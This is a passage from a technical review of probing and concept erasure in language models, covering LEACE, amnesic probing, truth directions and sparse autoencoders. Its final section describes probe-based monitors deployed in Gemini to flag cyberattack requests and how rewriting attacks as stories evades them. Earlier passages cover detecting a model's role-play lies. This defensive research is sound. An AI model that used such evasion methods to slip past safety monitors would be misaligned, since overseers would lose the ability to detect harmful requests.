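Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT Base with 18 tags and visible words, editing one layer at a time. LEACE reduced the rank of the activations (the number of dimensions they span) by 17. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced it by 360, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

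Erasing with INLP did the most damage at layer 6. Erasing with LEACE changed accuracy little up to layer 8 and caused the largest drop at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11 when the words were visible, a loss of 41 points. Part of speech is easiest to read much earlier in BERT, so removal did not do the most harm at the layer where a probe does best.

Belrose and colleagues infer that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. Their results could also arise because BERT restores the feature after an early edit. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers above it, accuracy was about 6 to 13 points lower than usual. After edits to later layers, it was 17 to 46 points lower. A small effect at layer 3 may therefore mean that later blocks rebuilt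 the feature, not that they do not use it.

### Concept scrubbing

To prevent such repairs, *LEACE* introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the feature at every layer. Belrose and colleagues fitted and applied the erasers one layer at a time, fitting each to the activations produced after all the earlier edits. Erasers fitted on the unedited model would not work, because an edit at one layer changes the activations at the next. INLP is too destructive for concept scrubbing, since applying it at many layers reduces a model's output to gibberish.

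They scrubbed part of speech from seven GPT-style models. They fitted the erasers on about 4 million automatically tagged tokens and tested on as many more. The table gives the bits each model needed to encode one byte of text, where lower is better. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) erases the same linear information with orthogonal projections. The last column is for a predictor that uses only token frequency.

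| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
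| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random removal had almost no effect, while scrubbing part of speech severely damaged every model. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely on linearly encoded part of speech. They add that they would have overestimated this reliance if they had used only SAL.

LEACE may also overestimate how much a model depends on word-class information. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models did worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Removing only word-class information should leave a model able to predict from token frequencies, so some of the damage probably has another cause, such as activations unlike any in training. In early experiments, LEACE made the activations at some layers grow without limit, because an oblique projection can lengthen a vector. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending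 LEACE with an orthogonal projection wherever LEACE alone would have increased the total variance.

### Three erasers compared

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, 2025) ran the full amnesic procedure on BERT with all three erasers, for the three grammatical features whose original data they could obtain. In each pair, the first number is word accuracy after removing the feature, and the second is word accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy before the edits was 94.1%.

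| Eraser | Type of dependency link | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

Unlike INLP, mean projection and LEACE gave an interpretable result for dependency links. They removed 41 directions instead of 779, and removing the feature had a larger effect than removing random directions. Restoring the labels also brought accuracy to at least 96.6% for all three features, compared with 87.1% for dependency links after INLP.

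The original result for fine-grained part of speech did not reproduce with INLP. This time INLP had to remove 765 of the 768 dimensions, and removing dimensions at random did more harm than removing the feature. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to random factors such as initial weights. They report single runs, but repeating some experiments gave similar results.

The estimated importance of a feature depends heavily on the method used to remove it. Removing coarse part of speech lowered BERT's performance by 32 points in the original INLP experiment, 21 in the reproduction, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. All of these methods aim to stop a linear classifier from reading the same feature, so most of the original 32-point drop probably came from losing other information that INLP removed. BERT does seem to use part of speech at its last layer, but much less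 than amnesic probing first suggested.

Matching the random control by number of directions is also imperfect. With the words hidden, the activations had an average cosine of 0.86 to the originals after LEACE removed fine-grained part of speech, but 0.97 after 45 random directions were removed. The random edit was smaller, so it would underestimate the damage from an irrelevant change as large as LEACE's. For INLP, the random edit was larger. Removing 738 random directions left a cosine of 0.19, while removing 738 directions for dependency links left 0.50. A control matched to the size of the edit would be more informative for all three methods.

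### Completeness and selectiveness

An ideal edit would change everything the activations encode about the chosen feature and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured the two requirements separately. Completeness is how fully the edit changes the target feature, and selectiveness is how little it changes other features. (They call the latter selectivity, but it has nothing to do with control tasks.)

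Their test case was BERT's choice between "locks" and "lock" for the hidden verb in sentences such as "The boy with the keys … the door". The target was the number of the subject, "boy", and the feature to preserve was the number of "keys". They trained separate validation probes for the two, on data in which the two numbers were independent. If a validation probe gives the subject a probability $p$ of being singular after the edit, the completeness of the removal is

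$$1-2\,\big|p-\tfrac12\big| ,$$

averaged over the test examples. It is 1 if the probe is always undecided and 0 if it is always certain. Selectiveness is 1 if the other probe's probabilities stay the same.

At the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectiveness. RLACE, a related method that looks for the smallest subspace to remove, did about as well. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but pushes each activation across the boundary to the opposite grammatical number instead of removing number. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectiveness. Nonlinear edits that also switched number were complete but much less selective at the last layer, though they did better than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9.

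Canby and colleagues argue that the idea of removal is itself the problem. Every English subject is singular or plural, so no sentence would produce an activation that lacks grammatical number, and the validation probes were never trained on one. Changing "boy" to "boys", by contrast, produces activations that resemble those of a real sentence.

This explanation also means that the low score does not prove that information about the subject remains. A validation probe that classified every edited subject as singular with 99% confidence would give a completeness of 0.02, even though its output no longer depended on the subject. Training a new probe on the edited activations would be a better test. Canby and colleagues did not test mean projection or LEACE.

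### How removal can miss real use

If removing a feature leaves the output unchanged, the model may still use that feature, because the removal may have left a nonlinear trace of it. Ravfogel and colleagues found that 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. A transformer's later MLPs could recover the feature in the same way.

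The nonlinear eraser in *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network to predict the feature, then uses the network's gradients to move each activation towards the decision boundary. But an eraser designed against one kind of nonlinear classifier may fail against another. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the activations could hold a feature in encrypted form.

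The model may also have another copy of the feature. Erasing grammatical number from the vector at "boy" does not remove any number information that attention has already copied to the verb's position. Even if every token in a layer is edited, later blocks can recompute the feature from the surrounding words, as BERT apparently did with part of speech. Concept scrubbing prevents much of this recomputation, but it requires an edit at every layer.

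### How damage can look like use

A drop in performance can mislead as well. Suppose a model judges sentiment from the sign of $x_1$ alone, while $x_2$ encodes the subject's number. If the two features are correlated in the probe's training data, the probe for number might learn the direction $(0.6,0.8)$. Projecting it out changes the first coordinate to

$$0.64\,x_1-0.48\,x_2 .$$

After the edit, the model's sentiment classification depends on grammatical number, which did not affect it before. The model originally classified a sentence at $(1,2)$ as positive, but the sentence's first coordinate is now −0.32, so the model classifies it as negative. An experimenter who saw only the fall in accuracy would wrongly conclude that the model had been using number to classify sentiment.

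Kumar and colleagues produced this error in practice. They trained classifiers on data in which an irrelevant feature never varied, so they could not learn to use it, and then removed the feature with INLP. Removing negation reduced a classifier that detects contradictions to guessing at every level of correlation between negation and contradiction they tried, except zero. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, when accuracy first began to fall, the edited classifier depended more on the irrelevant feature than the original had. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any eraser on a classifier known not to use the feature, where it should have no effect.

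LEACE avoids the slanted probe, but it can still damage features that correlate with the erased one. After a perfect linear erasure of part of speech, no linear function of the activations can correlate with part of speech. Word frequency does correlate with it, because grammatical words are far more common than most nouns and verbs. If a model encoded frequency linearly and exactly, the erasure would have to damage that encoding, and any harm to word prediction could come partly from the loss of frequency information. Balancing the data so that frequency and part of speech are independent would help with this particular correlation.

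Finally, the edited activations may be unlike any the model has processed, and the model may then fail for reasons unrelated to the feature. Restoring the labels does not fully rule this out, because the retrained output layer can adapt to the edited activations while it learns to use the labels.

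## Does a probe's success predict or control what the model says?

Removing a feature can damage a model for reasons unrelated to that feature, so researchers have also looked for other evidence that a probe's findings matter. Some compare many models to see whether those with higher probe scores behave better. Others add a probe's direction to a model's activations and check whether the output changes as expected. So far, syntax probe scores have hardly predicted how well models handle grammar. Directions for truth can change a model's answers, but some have a much larger effect than others that classify just as well.

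### Thirty-two models and three syntax probes

If models rely on the parse trees that structural probes recover, one might expect models that yield more accurate trees to make fewer grammatical errors. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained three probes on news text: the structural probe, its orthogonal version, and a head-word probe that predicts which word each word depends on. Before probing, they subtracted each word's embedding from its activation to reduce the influence of the word's own meaning.

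They then applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP, the collection of minimal pairs described earlier, and fitted the regression

$$y=\beta_0+\beta_1x+\varepsilon .$$

Here $x$ is a model's average probe score and $y$ is its accuracy on BLiMP. Each model is one data point. Adjusted $R^2$ is roughly the share of the variation in BLiMP accuracy that the probe score accounts for. It can fall below zero when the score accounts for almost none of the variation.

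| Probe | Slope $\beta_1$ | p-value | Adjusted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

In the structural probe's regression, a model whose trees are 10 points more accurate is predicted to score only 1.3 points higher on BLiMP, and this relation is not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues also ran the regression separately for each of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena. They found a significant relation only for anaphor agreement (whether a word such as "himself" matches the noun it refers to). The slopes were slightly negative for subject–verb agreement, which should depend on the tree.

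### A control based on word meanings

Some models may have better activations, which could raise both their probe scores and their BLiMP accuracy even if the two were otherwise unrelated. To allow for this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a control probe with the same linear form but a non-syntactic target. It estimates the distance between the GloVe vectors (static word embeddings) of two words in a sentence. The two words always have the same part of speech, so the probe cannot succeed by telling nouns from verbs. When they placed 500 words in ten different contexts each, the probe's projection of a word hardly varied, which confirmed that it was not using context.

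A regression that includes both scores shows what a syntax probe predicts beyond the control. For anaphor agreement, adding the control barely changed the structural probe's slope, from 0.165 to 0.168, so the control does not explain that correlation. Agarwal and colleagues still suspect the correlation is spurious, because the control probe also predicted how well models handle irregular word forms, which have no obvious connection to distances between word meanings. The models also got about 93% to 100% of the anaphor pairs right, so the correlation depends on small differences in accuracy.

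### The link that should matter

A probe's score for the whole tree might not show whether it found the one link that a sentence pair depends on. To choose correctly between "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence with "donates", a model needs to connect the verb with "guests", not "waiter". For four difficult sets of pairs, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the structural probe found the critical link and whether the model got the pair right. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

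That is about what unrelated outcomes would produce. If the probe found 60% of the links and the model independently got 60% of the pairs right, the outcomes would match in $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=52\%$ of cases.

They also compared the trees for pairs that a model got right with those for pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had at least five models whose trees were significantly more accurate for the pairs the model got right.

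### What the comparison shows about a single model

The regression has too few data points to rule out a relation. Its adjusted $R^2$ of 0.049 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and if the 32 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.57. The models are not independent, since Agarwal and colleagues include four sizes of GPT-2, four of Pythia and five Llama models. The tests for individual phenomena are stricter because they correct for testing 13 at once, so a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to count as significant.

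There was also little variation to explain, because most models scored between about 78% and 86% on BLiMP as a whole and their structural probe scores covered a similarly narrow range.

A given model might use its parse tree even if the regression gave a precise estimate of zero. Suppose every model used its tree to choose between "donate" and "donates", and all the models encoded the tree about equally well. Differences in their BLiMP accuracy would then come from other sources, such as vocabulary, and the regression would show no relationship, even though destroying the tree would lower every model's accuracy. The negative result therefore leaves the question of causal use open, although Agarwal and colleagues suggest that it preempts the question.

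Their comparisons within each model are more relevant to this question, but the probe could still cause a mismatch there. Structural probes often miss links between distant words, and these difficult pairs depend on such links, so the model may represent a link that the probe cannot find. The study does support Agarwal and colleagues' practical conclusion that researchers who want to know how well a model handles grammar should test it directly instead of relying on a probe's score.

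### A direction for truth

Changing the activations of a single model avoids the problems of comparing different models. Truth is a useful test case because researchers can ask a model to label a statement as true or false, then try to reverse its answer.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote simple statements from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'". Other sets compare numbers, negate the statements with "not", or join two of them with "and" or "or". The statements are deliberately easy, so if a probe fails, the model's ignorance is unlikely to be the reason.

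A probe for truth might detect only whether a text is probable. For the Spanish translations, the truth of a statement correlated at 0.95 with the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it. For the negated translations the correlation was −0.89, because the model most often predicts the correct translation after "does not mean", which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark also built a dataset called *likely* from text that makes no factual claim and ends in either a very probable or a less probable token. Probes trained on it did worse than chance on some sets of statements, so the models' activations encode something about truth beyond probability.

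To find where to intervene, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that asked whether Chicago is in Canada and copied in activations from a run about Toronto. This pushed the answer towards "TRUE" when they copied activations at the city's name, the end of the statement or the end of the prompt. They chose to probe and edit activations at the end of the statement, where the model has read the whole statement but is not yet about to answer.

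### Same accuracy, different effects

They compared two ways of choosing a direction, logistic regression and the difference of means. They scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. To measure the effect on false statements, let $D$ be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The normalised effect is

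$$\frac{D_{\text{false, edited}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}} .$$

The effect is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if the model becomes as confident in the edited false statements as in real true ones. For true statements, the direction was subtracted and the reverse effect measured. The table gives both effects, false-to-true first, on Spanish translations that none of the probes were trained on.

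| Training data | Probe | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| Number comparisons, both kinds | Logistic regression | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 1.02 |
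| Number comparisons, both kinds | Difference of means | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| *Likely* | Logistic regression | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.18 / 0.46 |
| *Likely* | Difference of means | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means had a much larger effect than logistic regression, although the two classified the translations with very similar accuracy. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap in effect was much smaller, and logistic regression was sometimes better at making the model treat true statements as false.

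Marks and Tegmark attribute the difference to interference from other features, which leads logistic regression to a direction that separates true from false statements well but isn't the direction along which the model represents truth.

The scaling also matters. If $w$ is the logistic-regression direction and $\Delta\mu$ the difference of means, the vector added to a false statement is

$$\frac{w\cdot\Delta\mu}{w\cdot w}\,w ,$$

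which is the projection of $\Delta\mu$ onto $w$. If the cosine between $w$ and $\Delta\mu$ is $c$, this vector is only $c$ times as long as $\Delta\mu$, and it moves the activation only $c^2$ times as far in the direction of $\Delta\mu$. For a cosine of 0.4, that is 16%. The logistic-regression edits were therefore smaller, and some of their weakness may come from their size. An experiment with edits of equal length would separate the two explanations.

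A more serious doubt comes from the last row of the table, where the difference of means for *likely* text had a large effect in both models despite being a poor guide to truth. Because truth and probability correlate strongly in the Spanish translations, an edit that makes a statement seem more probable may have nearly the same effect as one that makes it seem true. Marks and Tegmark do not explain this result. Repeating the test on negated translations, where the correlation is reversed, would help distinguish the two effects.

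### Two dimensions of truth

Truth probes trained only on statements without "not" often fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that two directions account for much of this failure. They modelled the activation for a statement as

$$x\approx\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P ,$$

where $\mu$ is the average for statements of that type on the same topic. The label $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

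The product $\tau p$ indicates whether the statement would be true without "not". "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so $\tau p=1$, the same value as for "Paris is in France". This fits Marks and Tegmark's suggestion that some of their probes detected close association, such as between Paris and France, instead of truth.

In this model, the difference between true and false affirmative statements is $2(t_G+t_P)$, and the difference for negated statements is $2(t_G-t_P)$. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements therefore separates the means of the negated ones in proportion to

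$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2 .$$

If the two directions are equally long, the probe cannot separate true from false negated statements. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe classifies them backwards. The same formula could explain why Marks and Tegmark found that, in LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for cities and negated cities were opposite in early layers, at right angles in middle layers and aligned in later ones.

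Bürger and colleagues estimated the directions in LLaMA3-8B from statements on six topics. Along $t_G$, a random true statement scored higher than a random false one 98% of the time, whether or not the statements were negated. Similar pairs of directions appeared in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. Two dimensions are a minimum, because a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities after Bürger and colleagues projected out both directions. That probe did not transfer to other topics.

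They also built a classifier from $t_G$ and a direction for negation, and tested it on answers that LLaMA3-8B gave while playing roles such as an estate agent selling a house with termites. Some roles gave the model a reason to lie. The classifier distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 clearly truthful answers with 94% accuracy, compared with 90% for the difference of means and 79% for logistic regression. On ordinary statements about new topics, logistic regression did as well as the new classifier. The role-play test is small, and one researcher sorted the answers by hand, leaving out ambiguous cases. Bürger and colleagues ran no interventions, so their results do not show whether the model uses either direction.

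### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer?

A probe direction may combine features that affect the output with others that do not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate them in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False", and took $t_G$ as their probe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) then rewrote each activation as a sum of learned directions $d_i$ with strengths $f_i$, which also divides the probe's score into parts:

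$$w\cdot x\approx\sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i).$$

They ranked the SAE's 16,384 features in two ways: by $|w\cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe, and by how much a small change in the feature's strength would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 in each ranking shared only 12 features. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features closest to the probe were not among those to which the output was most sensitive.

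They then subtracted groups of features from the residual stream. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing an equal number of features that ranked highly only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes were not just a breakdown in its output. However, removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score more than removing the shared ones did.

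The direction as a whole does affect the output. Projecting it out changed 18% of answers, and removing 16 shared features had two thirds of that effect. Tiwari and colleagues also chose 16 features by how strongly each was active as well as by its alignment with the probe, and removing these changed 17.6% of answers. The probe can therefore help to find features that affect the answers, but alignment alone is a poor way to choose them.

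Removing shared features changed 90 of the model's 800 answers, 86 from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The model had originally answered "True" 710 times, which explains part of the imbalance, but "True" answers also changed at a higher rate (12%, compared with 4% of "False" answers). The edit may simply have made the model less inclined to answer "True". It did not make the model more honest, since accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

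This is a small study of one probe, one layer and one model. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12% versus 8.5%. They left logistic regression out of the main experiment because the features it ranked highest depended on the strength of regularisation. Strong regularisation replaced most of its top 30 features but hardly changed its accuracy.

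### Probes or sparse autoencoders?

A probe needs labelled examples of a chosen feature, whereas an SAE learns its directions without labels and so can find features nobody thought to look for. If those directions match the model's own features, a classifier built on a few of them should need less data than an ordinary probe and be less easily misled.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with five standard methods applied directly to the activations. They used 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained logistic regression on the SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. To avoid choosing a winner by its test score, they selected the best method on validation data, once with SAE probes among the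 options and once without, and then tested the selected methods.

With plenty of balanced data, adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average score. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage with few examples or unbalanced classes, and in a direct comparison they did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong. They transferred less well to changed data. One feature that appeared to detect the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, where guessing would score 0.5. The feature did not respond to the French phrase.

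Weak baselines can make SAEs look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat ordinary probes on about 20% of tasks when the SAE probes could use every token and the ordinary probes only the last one. That share fell to 9% when the ordinary probes could also use every token.

SAEs were more useful for examining the data. One feature responded to ungrammatical sentences but often did not match the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English, because many of those sentences were mislabelled. Another feature showed that texts written by ChatGPT tended to end in a full stop and human texts in a space, a difference that a probe could use to tell them apart. Kantamneni and colleagues later used logistic regression to find both problems too. SAEs still have the advantage of splitting a probe's score into features that a researcher can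 inspect separately.

Later work has not clearly changed this picture. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a new training objective on 113 tasks with a small Pythia model, and found no improvement over a standard SAE in probes that used one, two or five features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that when there are more features than dimensions, both linear probes and SAEs can fail on new combinations of familiar features, such as features 1 and 3 if they never occurred together in training. Sparse coding, which searches for the best combination of directions separately for each activation, recovered the features in cases where SAEs did not. However, that comparison requires knowing the true features, which are unknown for real language models.

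### Probes as detectors

A probe used only to flag inputs has to predict correctly on new inputs and take little compute. The model doesn't have to use the direction the probe reads. Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because the model computes its activations anyway, running a probe on them takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have another language model check each request.

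Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that ordinary linear probes failed on long inputs. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed inside hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
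|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 19.7 |

The first failure comes from averaging, since a 100-token request among 900,000 tokens contributes only one part in 9,000 to the score. Taking the highest moving average instead keeps the request from being diluted, a method that Kramár and colleagues credit to a 2025 paper by Cunningham and colleagues. But a long harmless prompt then has many more chances to contain a passage that triggers a false alarm.

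The attention probe learns which tokens to weight most. It first passes each activation through a small MLP, so it is not a linear probe. Combining it with short windows gave a better balance. An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but training it took 22 times as much compute.

Kramár and colleagues accepted a probe's answer when its score was clearly high or low and sent uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

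Deliberate evasion remains a problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the windowed attention probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. If the model does not use the features that a probe reads, an attacker could also avoid detection by changing those features, without making the model any less helpful.
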